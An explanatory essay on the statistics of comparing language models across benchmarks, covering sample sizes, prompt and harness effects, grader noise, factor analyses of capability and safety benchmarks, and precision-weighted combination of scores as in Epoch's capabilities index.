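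Miller gives a formula for how many questions a paired comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap d at the usual 5% significance level, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/d²

where v is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on one question. He calculates that a 3-point gap takes about 969 questions and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. But his example contains a slip. It gives each model a variance of 1/12 and their scores a correlation of 0.5, which makes v equal to 1/12, while he uses 1/9. The correct answer for his example is 727. However, the example also leaves out prediction noise. With the v of 0.24 from the running example, a 3-point gap takes about 2,100 questions, and A's 200 questions can reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points.

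Small benchmarks therefore can't reliably rank close rivals. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, 97.6% to 87.8%, amounts to about four problems. The best case for Astra is that it solved everything Fable 5.1 solved and four more. But if the models were equally good, and each of those four problems was equally likely to be solved by either model alone, one model or the other would solve all four one time in eight. The lead is therefore weak evidence that Astra would also score higher on a new set of similar problems.

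### Another checkpoint from training

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's benchmark score moves during training even when the model is barely improving. Over the last 30 checkpoints (saved versions) of a one-billion-parameter model, the highest and lowest scores on ARC Challenge, a science exam, differed by 1.7 points. This variation matters to developers, who often choose between training datasets by testing them on small models first and hoping that the ranking will hold for large ones.

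Heineman and colleagues define noise as the standard deviation of a model's score over its final training checkpoints, and signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, with both divided by the average score. This signal includes any error in the scores, so it differs from the variance of S. The researchers ranked 25 training datasets by the scores of existing small models trained on each one, then checked whether one-billion-parameter models gave the same ranking. The ratio of signal to noise explained 63% of the variation in how well a benchmark's rankings matched, while neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor. Averaging scores over checkpoints raised the share of dataset pairs that a 30-benchmark average ranked correctly from 68.9% to 71.3%.

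For someone choosing between finished models, checkpoint variation isn't noise. The company releases one checkpoint, and that is the model its customers use.

### Wording, option order and solved examples

Li and Ni tested prompts with no randomness in the answers. They compared 15 small open models on multiple-choice questions and took the option letter to which each model gave the highest probability, so running the same prompt again gave the same result. They wrote the instructions in four ways and put the answer options in four orders, which made 16 versions of each question. They ran each version both *zero-shot*, with no solved examples in the prompt, and *two-shot*, with two.

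On 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy, an easier science exam, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points zero-shot and trailed it by 16.6 points two-shot. With that many questions, the standard error of each score is at most about one point, so the choice of questions can't explain a 20-point swing. Across four benchmarks, 16 of 270 comparisons between models reversed this way.

Fifteen of those 16 reversals involve Llama-3.2-3B, so they are mostly one finding. The model's average accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 88.5% zero-shot to 67.7% two-shot, and the format of the examples seems to be the cause. With the answer options in their original order, two-shot accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when Li and Ni presented the same two examples as earlier chat turns instead of as text before the question.

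Li and Ni propose a rule for deciding which settings to average over. If the reported result doesn't name the setting, and any one choice could stand in for another, as with wording and option order, then the setting is a source of replicates and researchers should average over it. If the result does name the setting, as in "two-shot accuracy", then each choice measures something different about the models. Li and Ni call such a setting a *protocol* and compare models separately under each choice. Researchers should classify settings before they see the data and treat doubtful cases as protocols.

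That default makes sense because averaging protocols that disagree is a worse mistake than separating protocols that agree. Averaging the zero-shot and two-shot results puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. It produces a single winner in 15 of the 16 reversed comparisons. Keeping the protocols apart when they agree only makes real differences harder to detect. On simulated benchmarks with stable rankings, Li and Ni's method gave the right verdict for 89.5% of pairs, while the averaged comparison found a winner for nearly all of them.

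The rule depends partly on what people usually report. A report of two-shot accuracy can omit whether the examples were given as chat turns, yet that choice changed one model's score by about 20 points. Treating doubtful cases as protocols would catch this only if someone noticed that there was a choice.

Averaging over prompts also requires every model to get the same prompts. Li and Ni compared each model with itself, using half of its 16 versions against the other half, so any winner was false. Comparing averages produced a false winner in 18.7% of these tests. Their own method, which requires a clear lead for the same side under both protocols, produced one in 3.6%. More questions wouldn't solve this, because a wording that helps a model can help it on every question. Jo and Wilson found the same kind of persistent effect in benchmarks with one wording per question.

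### The grader

If a language model grades the answers, researchers can have it grade the same answers twice to see how much its decisions vary. Software with fixed rules always gives the same grades, including wrong ones, as when it rejected the correct answer "$7.00" in GSM8K. Wang counts the method of extracting the final answer from a model's response as another source of noise, and researchers must try more than one method to measure it.

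Random marking errors add noise to a benchmark's scores and also reduce its loading, because they shrink the average gap between models. If a grader reverses 5% of its marks at random, a model with a true accuracy of 60% scores 59% on average, and a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 77%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 18.

The scoring rule can matter more than the accuracy of the marking. Heineman and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marks with a measure of how much probability a model gives to the correct answer. This raised the signal-to-noise ratio on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, from 2.0 to 41.8. But the new score also measures something different, since a model may give a correct program a fairly high probability and still fail to write one.

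### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model must learn to play without instructions. Its score is based on the number of actions a person needs divided by the number the model needs, squared. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1% for that level, instead of the 10% it would get without squaring.

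In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores on the same day for GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

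The two best scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, so the fairer comparison is along each row of this table.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

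TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The harness also affects how well the benchmark separates the effort levels. Their scores span 45 points in the Standard harness but only 3 in the Provider Adapter, where every score is close to the maximum.

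OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained in July how a harness could have such a large effect, using tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each step. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show an even larger effect from similar features. Rerunning the original harness many times would not have revealed the problem, because the scores would have stayed near 13%.

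Comparisons between models are unreliable when the harnesses differ. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI compared Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The games also differed, with Sol tested on the public set and Opus 5 on a semi-private set. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If OpenAI's settings had raised both scores by the same factor, Sol would have reached about 22% on the semi-private games, behind Opus 5.

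The Decoder reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI's results by ruling out any harness built for the benchmark. He accepts general settings that are open to all of a company's API customers, provided that the settings and costs are clearly reported. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for, but 0% on an unfamiliar game.

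ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes between the two harnesses, in effect treating them as protocols in Li and Ni's sense. This seems right, because an average of the two scores would serve neither researchers nor customers. A researcher comparing models under identical conditions needs the Standard score, while a customer who will use OpenAI's own context features learns more from the Provider Adapter score.

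### What averaging can and can't remove

Once researchers have decided what counts as a replicate, they can calculate how much averaging will help. Let r be the *repeatability* of a benchmark, the share of the variance across models that reappears in a new replicate. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the repeatability of an average of K replicates:

r(K) = K × r/(1 + (K − 1) × r)

Averaging K replicates keeps the variance that recurs and divides the rest by K, so four replicates raise a repeatability of 0.50 to 0.80. Li and Ni used one version of the prompt to measure how difficult each question was for a given model, and the repeatability was never above 0.65. Averaging over four versions would raise 0.65 to 0.88.

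A repeatable score can still be unreliable, because errors can recur too. In the running example, the noise variance is 20 for A and 40 for B. Suppose each replicate uses new wording and fresh answers to the same questions. For A, suppose 10 of the 20 changes between replicates, with 6 from randomness in the answers (0.12/200, converted to squared points) and 4 from wording. For B, suppose 12 of the 40 changes.

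| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Signal variance | 80 | 80 |
| Error that recurs | 10 | 28 |
| Error that changes | 10 | 12 |
| Repeatability, one replicate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Repeatability, average of four | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Reliability, one replicate | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Reliability, average of four | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Highest reliability that averaging can reach | 0.89 | 0.74 |

Even after averaging four replicates, more than a quarter of the variance in B's scores has nothing to do with capability. Repeating the benchmarks doesn't reveal this because the same errors recur each time, so A and B look equally reliable, and their averages look almost perfect. These errors are unrelated between A and B, which is why Spearman's correction gave a correlation of 0.81 instead of 1 when it used reliabilities of 0.90 from repeated measurements.

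A recurring error might come from a harness that discards reasoning, a fixed grading rule, the particular questions on the test, or a skill that raises scores on only one of the benchmarks. Repeating A would show that 90 of its 100 units of variance are stable, but not that 80 of those 90 are signal. The estimate of 80 comes from A's covariance with B, and it is correct only if the errors that recur on A are unrelated to those that recur on B.

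## Is the disagreement noise, or do the benchmarks test different abilities?

Some of what the two-benchmark split counts as noise may be real skill. Suppose A contains geometry questions and B has none. A model that is unusually good at geometry will score higher on A every time, but the split includes this advantage in A's 20 points of noise.

In the previous section, 6 of those 20 points came from randomness in the models' answers. If researchers rerun A with the same questions and the same wording, only those 6 points change, so A's variance is

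100 = 80 (shared with B) + 14 (stable, but only on A) + 6 (changes between runs)

A's repeatability is (80 + 14)/100 = 0.94 instead of the earlier 0.90, because the wording no longer changes. Its reliability as a measure of the capability it shares with B is still 0.80.

The 14 stable points also include the effects of flaws in A that stay the same on every run, so rerunning A can't separate those effects from skill. A second geometry benchmark with different questions and a different grader would help. If the models that do unexpectedly well on A also do unexpectedly well there, at least some of the 14 points reflect skill.

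*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains that social scientists look for two patterns in test scores. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (*convergent validity*), and more strongly than they correlate with tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*).

### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis applies this reasoning to many benchmarks at once, starting from the correlations between every pair. Suppose the researchers add two benchmarks to the running example. C tests mathematics, like A, and has the same variance as A. D tests coding, like B, and has the same variance as B. Suppose also that 8 of A's 14 stable points come from a mathematics skill that C rewards equally, and that 16 of B's 40 unshared points come from a coding skill that D rewards equally. The covariance is then 88 for A and C, 96 for B and D, and 80 for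 every other pair. The correlations are:

| | A (math) | C (math) | B (coding) | D (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A *factor* is an unobserved variable that would explain some of these correlations. Each benchmark has a loading on each factor, and researchers usually express loadings in standard deviations instead of points. If there were only one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks would equal the product of their loadings. A and C would each need a loading of 0.94 to correlate at 0.88, and B and D would each need a loading of 0.89 to correlate at 0.80. A and B would then correlate at 0.84, but they correlate at 0.73.

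Two factors reproduce the table exactly. A and C have loadings of 0.94 on a mathematics factor, and B and D have loadings of 0.89 on a coding factor. The two factors correlate at 0.87 because general capability raises both.

When a benchmark loads on only one factor, the square of its loading is the share of its variance that the factor explains. For A this share is 88%, and the other 12% is its *uniqueness*. The two-benchmark split counted 20% as noise, but 8 points of that were mathematics skill, which now counts as shared. Of the remaining 12 points, 6 change between runs and 6 are stable but appear only on A.

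The last step is to choose the number of factors, and researchers disagree about how. Most methods use *eigenvalues*, which measure the variance along each of a series of uncorrelated directions, ordered from largest to smallest. A direction with an eigenvalue of 1 has as much variance as a single benchmark. *Kaiser's rule* keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. *Parallel analysis* keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data with the same number of models and benchmarks would usually produce.

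Taken together, A, B, C and D have eigenvalues of 3.30, 0.38, 0.20 and 0.12, so both rules keep one factor. Yet the scores contain a general capability, a mathematics skill and a coding skill. A study that keeps one factor therefore shows that one dimension dominates, but smaller abilities may still exist.

### The evidence for one dominant factor

Real benchmarks agree with one another about as closely as A and B do. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (rank correlation compares the order of the models, not their scores). The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Another paragraph of Epoch's analysis swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake. If 0.79 is the same-category figure, the gap is what we would expect if different subjects required separate skills,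 but it is small compared with the overall agreement among the benchmarks.

Some of these correlations are very uncertain, because a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to qualify. With five models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.73 runs from about −0.43 to 0.98. The median over many pairs is steadier, but a wide range of model release dates can raise it. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that cover a long period tend to agree. For example, results for METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any test would put those two in the same order.

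*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. The share it explained on each benchmark, which is the square of that benchmark's loading, ranged from 59% for Humanity's Last Exam (loading 0.77) to 89% for GPQA Diamond (loading 0.94).

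### How much of the factor is model size?

Larger models do better on most tasks, so a dominant factor could largely reflect size. *Quantifying construct validity* examines this using 4,395 open models' scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of language and reasoning problems. The scores come from a leaderboard whose models range from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters. According to Zhu's summary in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), an ordinary factor analysis found that one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and adjusting every score for model size lowered the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

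The thesis proposes a *structured capabilities model*, which builds size into the factor analysis:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + residual

score = loading × capability + error

Here w is the effect of size on a capability. The model can include several capabilities, each with its own w. Size affects scores only through the capabilities, and each subtask has its own error. The thesis also transforms the scores so that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve that starts at the rate expected from guessing and levels off near 100%.

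*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that this model fits better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalize complexity, and that the dominant factor disappears. The model also predicts scores on subtasks left out of the fit more accurately than a method that uses *principal component analysis* (PCA). PCA finds the directions with the most variance but treats none of that variance as error, so quirks of individual benchmarks can distort its estimates of capability.

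These results suggest that abilities are easier to tell apart among models of similar size. The size-related part of capability is still real, because larger models do solve more problems. If size accounts for 50 of the 80 points of signal variance in the running example, adjusting for size leaves a signal variance of 30. A's variance is then 50, B's is 70, and their correlation falls from 0.73 to 0.51. All 80 points are relevant to someone choosing between a large model and a small one, but only the remaining 30 are relevant to a researcher comparing training methods at a fixed size.

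### The evidence for several abilities

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time. The first component captured about half of the variance and had a positive weight for every benchmark. The second, which is the largest pattern left after removing the first, was only borderline larger than random data would produce. Its weights were positive for tests of agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative for two vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

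Many models had missing scores, which Epoch estimated from those of the five most similar models. These estimates could make models from the same company look more alike than they are. Lee's later split of the index by subject also favored Claude in software engineering, though OpenAI's own coding results didn't.

The post describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on them all at once. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its Claude models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world.

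In the contingent world, the 80 points that A and B share would mostly measure how much each developer had invested overall. The shared score would still predict results on tasks that developers were working on, but it could be a poor predictor for a skill they had all neglected.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They gave the factors names such as long-document comprehension, specialized knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. When the researchers removed a random 30% of the models and repeated the analysis, all eight factors reappeared in nearly the same form.

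But eight is probably too many. Maimon and colleagues chose the number with Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule tends to keep too many factors when there are so many tasks and so few models. Even if the 44 tasks had nothing in common, a sample of 60 models would produce more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1 by chance. One of the eight factors, social and ethical judgment, has no loading above 0.38, so it explains at most about 14% of the variance on any task. The analysis also assumes that the factors are uncorrelated. Zhu notes that this kind of assumption spreads general capability across several factors, so finding eight factors doesn't rule out a dominant one. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

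The clearest case against a single factor comes from safety benchmarks. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with item response theory, then ran a factor analysis on the correlations between those abilities, using the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Three factors explained 77%, and the researchers named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

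Models that refuse more strictly score higher on some safety benchmarks and lower on others. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and abilities on it correlate with those on the other two at between −0.67 and −0.77. The two-benchmark split assumes that both scores rise with the same underlying quantity, so applying it to HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard would give a negative signal variance, which is impossible.

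The other two factors are less convincing, since each rests on only two benchmarks. The truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so its name describes only one of the two. The contextual harm factor combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks graded by string matching, so it could reflect the grading method instead of an ability. Safety benchmarks also measure how developers chose to make their models behave, so finding several factors among them doesn't mean that capability has several factors too.

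### When two tests of the same benchmarks disagree

Zhu asked whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure something that a general index misses. He used data as of July 6, 2026 from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where one operator ran twelve benchmarks in one harness. Four of the twelve are economic. GDPval compares models' work on professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests work at the command line, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test agents that use tools to serve customers. The main analysis used the 96 rows with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Each row is one model at one effort setting, so some models appear more than once.

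He fixed four hypotheses in advance, although according to his own file records he saved the plan only 59 minutes before capturing the data. Two hypotheses passed and two failed.

The first three hypotheses concern the structure of the scores. Parallel analysis kept one factor because the first eigenvalue, 9.53, was far above its cutoff of 1.79, while the second, 0.91, was below its cutoff of 1.57. Random data would rarely exceed these cutoffs. Zhu also extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was. It accounted for 74.5% of the variance the three explained, above Zhu's threshold of 50%.

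Few developers of frontier models publish parameter counts, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead of size. Release date alone explained about half of the variation in models' scores on the first factor. After the adjustment, the factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point drop he had predicted. The narrow miss matters little, because the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points and he says he set the threshold after misreading an earlier result.

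The third hypothesis was that the economic benchmarks would form their own factor after the adjustment. This failed too, because parallel analysis again kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. (Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate.) But two benchmarks that Zhu didn't class as economic also loaded on that factor, Terminal-Bench Hard (0.82) and AA-Omniscience (0.69), a knowledge test that penalizes false answers. This exploratory factor is therefore broader than paid work.

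To test his fourth hypothesis, he hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, testing the predictions on models left out of the fit. One version used only a model's average score on the other benchmarks. Another used its scores on three factors, which can give some benchmarks more influence than others. The average explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 80.8%, a gain of 3.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.5). The result was almost the same with one row per model.

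The structural test showed no separate economic factor, but the predictive test showed that one number wasn't enough. The running example's four benchmarks show how both can be right. Suppose we predict D, a coding benchmark, from A, B and C. Their average explains 66.5% of D's variance. The best weights explain 69.2%, with B given three times the weight of A or C because it also tests coding. That gain of 2.7 points is similar to Zhu's 3.7, yet parallel analysis would still keep one factor. Parallel analysis detects only abilities large enough to stand out from random data, but much smaller ones can improve predictions.

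Flexible weights have a small advantage even when there is only one ability, because they can give less weight to noisier benchmarks. If A, B, C and D shared only general capability, the best weights would explain 60.6% of D's variance and the average would explain 60.2%. This advantage might account for part of Zhu's gain, but probably not most of it. A single factor fitted to all eleven benchmarks would have been a fairer baseline than their average. Zhu did test the first of his three factors alone, and it explained only 11%, but that factor doesn't represent general capability because his scoring method removes most of what it shares with the other two.

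The gain also depends on the prediction method, which the plan didn't specify. With two linear methods, the three factors predicted all four economic benchmarks better than the average did, though the interval for the gain on τ²-Bench included zero under the main method. With two decision-tree methods, the average predicted all four better. The linear results deserve more weight because the tree methods were less accurate overall and tend to need more than 96 rows.

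The evidence supports reporting the benchmarks separately, because a single index loses some information about all of them, but it doesn't establish that the economic benchmarks measure a distinct ability to do paid work. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by an average of 0.048. When Zhu hid Terminal-Bench v2.1, its close relative Terminal-Bench Hard remained among the predictors. He suggests hiding all the economic benchmarks at once as a stricter test, but he didn't run it.

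### How the choice of data changes the number of factors

The studies differ in their models, their benchmarks and their rules for keeping factors, so their counts aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Models or settings | Benchmarks or tasks | Main rule | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
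| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 | Quality of fit, parallel analysis | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule, 85% of variance | 8 |

The number of factors can depend on the rule used to choose it, even on the same data. On Zhu's data, parallel analysis gives one factor, but a criterion that trades off fit against complexity gives four. On the safety data, the version of parallel analysis designed for factor analysis gives three factors, and the version designed for PCA gives two.

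The choice of models matters because wide differences in general capability can hide differences in specific skills. In the earlier example of frontier models, where the variance of general capability was 15 instead of 80, the correlation between A and B fell from 0.73 to 0.34. If the subject skills vary as much as before, the correlation between the two mathematics benchmarks, A and C, falls only from 0.88 to 0.66. The second eigenvalue rises from 0.38 to 0.93, almost enough to keep a second factor under Kaiser's rule, even though the benchmarks are the same. Benchmark disagreements about frontier models are therefore more likely to involve specific skills than the high correlations across all models suggest.

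The result also depends on what counts as a separate model. When Zhu kept one row per model instead of one per effort setting, the first factor's share of the shared variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. Extra effort probably helps more on some benchmarks than on others, which would create differences that a single factor can't explain.

The choice of benchmarks determines which skills can appear as factors, because a skill needs at least two benchmarks to show up as one. If the researchers drop C, the mathematics skill on A becomes leftover variance again. If they add ten more mathematics benchmarks, mathematics could dominate the first factor and coding would look like the specialty. In either case, a model with an unusual profile can be underrated. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may get low scores on its index even if they are very capable in their field.

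Haznitrama and colleagues may have found an ability that standard benchmarks miss. They gave models a visual version of Raven's matrices, a human intelligence test that involves completing patterns of shapes. Scores on it had almost no correlation (0.09) with models' average on 11 standard benchmarks, but correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual puzzles. If these correlations held up, visual reasoning would be an ability that the general factor doesn't capture. However, the 0.87 comes from six models and depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 while the other five scored below 10%. Confirming the result would take many more models and preferably a third visual benchmark with a different format.

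## How should two conflicting scores for one model be combined?

When two benchmarks disagree about a model, a plain average gives the noisier benchmark as much influence as the more accurate one. The variances from the two-benchmark split provide better weights. Suppose one of the 40 models in the running example scores 12 points above average on A and 4 points above average on B. The signal variance is 80, and the noise variance is 20 for A and 40 for B. The loadings are equal and the errors are unrelated.

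### Weighting by precision

The *precision* of a measurement is 1 divided by its noise variance, so A has a precision of 1/20 and B has a precision of 1/40. Before the model takes either test, the best guess is that its capability is average. Statisticians call this starting point a *prior*, and its precision is 1/80 because capabilities vary around the average with a variance of 80.

Let S be the model's capability in points above the average. If capabilities and errors follow normal distributions, the most probable value of S is the one that minimizes

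S²/80 + (12 − S)²/20 + (4 − S)²/40

Each term is the squared distance between S and one piece of evidence, divided by the variance of that evidence. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by 40 gives

S = 4 × (12 − S) + 2 × (4 − S)

so 7S = 56 and S = 8.0. The general formula, with both scores measured from their averages, is

estimate = [A/Var(e(A)) + B/Var(e(B))] / [1/Var(S) + 1/Var(e(A)) + 1/Var(e(B))]

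The denominator is the total precision, and the standard deviation of the estimate is 1 divided by its square root. Here the total precision is 7/80, so the standard deviation is √(80/7), or 3.4, and the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 14.6. Using A alone would give an estimate of 9.6 with a standard deviation of 4.0, so including B makes the estimate more precise even though B is the noisier benchmark.

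The plain average of 12 and 4 is also 8, by coincidence. A model that scored 4 on A and 12 on B would have the same plain average but an estimate of 5.7. The first model is probably more capable, but the chance is only about two in three.

The 3.4 leaves out an important uncertainty because it depends on the two loadings being equal, which data from only two benchmarks can't establish. If B's loading is 1.25 times A's, the same 40 models imply a signal variance of 64 and noise variances of 36 for A and 20 for B. B's precision as a measure of capability is then 1.25²/20, because the same noise matters less when the loading is larger. The estimate falls from 8.0 to 4.8. As B's loading rises from 0.80 to 1.50 times A's, the full range that fits the data, the estimate falls from 12 to 2.7.

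### Is the gap unusual?

The size of the disagreement doesn't affect the stated uncertainty. A model 24 points above average on A and 20 points below average on B would also get an estimate of 8.0 with a standard deviation of 3.4, even though the scores hardly seem to come from the same model. Researchers should therefore check the gap before they combine the scores.

The difference A − B has a variance of 60 across the 40 models, so its standard deviation is 7.7. The gap between 12 and 4 is 8 points, or about one standard deviation. Roughly 30% of models would have a gap at least that large in either direction, so this one needs no special explanation. A 44-point gap would be 5.7 standard deviations, so researchers should look for a broken harness, leaked questions or a very specialized model before trusting any average.

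The variance of 60 comes directly from the scores, so this check doesn't assume that the errors are unrelated. It compares one model's gap with the usual disagreement between the two benchmarks, whatever its cause. An ordinary gap may still reflect a real difference in skills.

The check needs a stricter threshold when researchers search all 40 models for the one with the largest gap. About two of the 40 would have gaps above 15 points by chance. The largest gap is surprising at the usual 5% level only if it reaches about 25 points.

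### Why top scores tend to fall

Without the prior, the two scores would give a weighted average of 9.3. The prior pulls this 14% of the way back to zero, an adjustment called *shrinkage*, because models near the average are more common than models far above it. A weighted average of 9.3 could come from a model at 6.0 with positive errors or from a model at 12.6 with negative errors, and there are about twice as many models near 6.0 as near 12.6.

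For the same reason, a model that tops one benchmark usually scores closer to the average on the next. The highest of 40 scores on A is typically about 22 points above the average, or 2.2 standard deviations. A's reliability is 0.80, so on average only 17 of those points reflect capability. The best prediction for the model's score on B is therefore 17 points above average, or 1.6 of B's standard deviations. The drop doesn't imply that the developer trained the model for benchmark A, although such training would make the drop larger.

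Shrinkage can also raise an estimate, depending on which group of models the prior is based on. Suppose the model with scores of 12 and 4 comes from a frontier developer, and frontier models average 15 points above the full group, with a variance of 15. The prior then has a mean of 15 instead of zero and a precision of 1/15. The estimate becomes 12.0, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Researchers should choose the group by something other than the scores, such as the release date.

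Shrinkage toward a single average doesn't change the order of models that have all taken the same tests, but it can when some have taken fewer. For example, a model that scored 11 points above average on B and never took A has an estimate of 7.3, which puts it behind the model with scores of 12 and 4.

### How Epoch's index combines many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies similar reasoning to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its main difficulty is missing data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) develops the method on 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, only 19% of the possible combinations. Averaging the available scores would favor models that developers had tested on easy benchmarks.

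The index instead estimates the difficulty of each benchmark along with the capability of each model:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score changes around that point. This is item response theory applied to whole benchmarks instead of individual questions.

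Models scored on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on one scale. If models scored on two benchmarks usually do worse on one of them, that benchmark is harder, and a score of 60% on it implies more capability than 60% on the other. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you stretch the scale and flatten every slope to match. Epoch fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

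Ho and colleagues chose the values that minimized the squared differences between actual and predicted scores, with a penalty on large values that works like a weak prior. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which uses a Bayesian model. Its prior for capability is flat over a very wide range, so it doesn't pull estimates toward the average. In the running example, a flat prior would give 9.3 instead of 8.0. The model at the top of the index therefore probably benefited a little from luck. The effect should be small for models with many scores, because their reliability is high.

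Anything that a single capability number fails to predict counts as error in the index. Each benchmark has its own amount of scatter around the curve, which includes chance, differences between harnesses, flawed questions and benchmark-specific abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on the software engineering test SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the two developers have different priorities, but the index counts these strengths as error. The index also assumes that errors on different benchmarks are unrelated, so its intervals will be too narrow if benchmarks share errors.

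Epoch has estimated the uncertainty of the index in several ways. In one, Ho and colleagues moved a model's capability away from its best value until the total error of the fit rose by 5%, and drew the error bar to that point. The bar shows how sensitive the fit is to the capability value, but it has no stated probability. Its length also depends on the size of the dataset, because 5% of the total error is larger when there are more scores. By standard least-squares theory, a 5% rise with this many scores corresponds to about seven standard errors.

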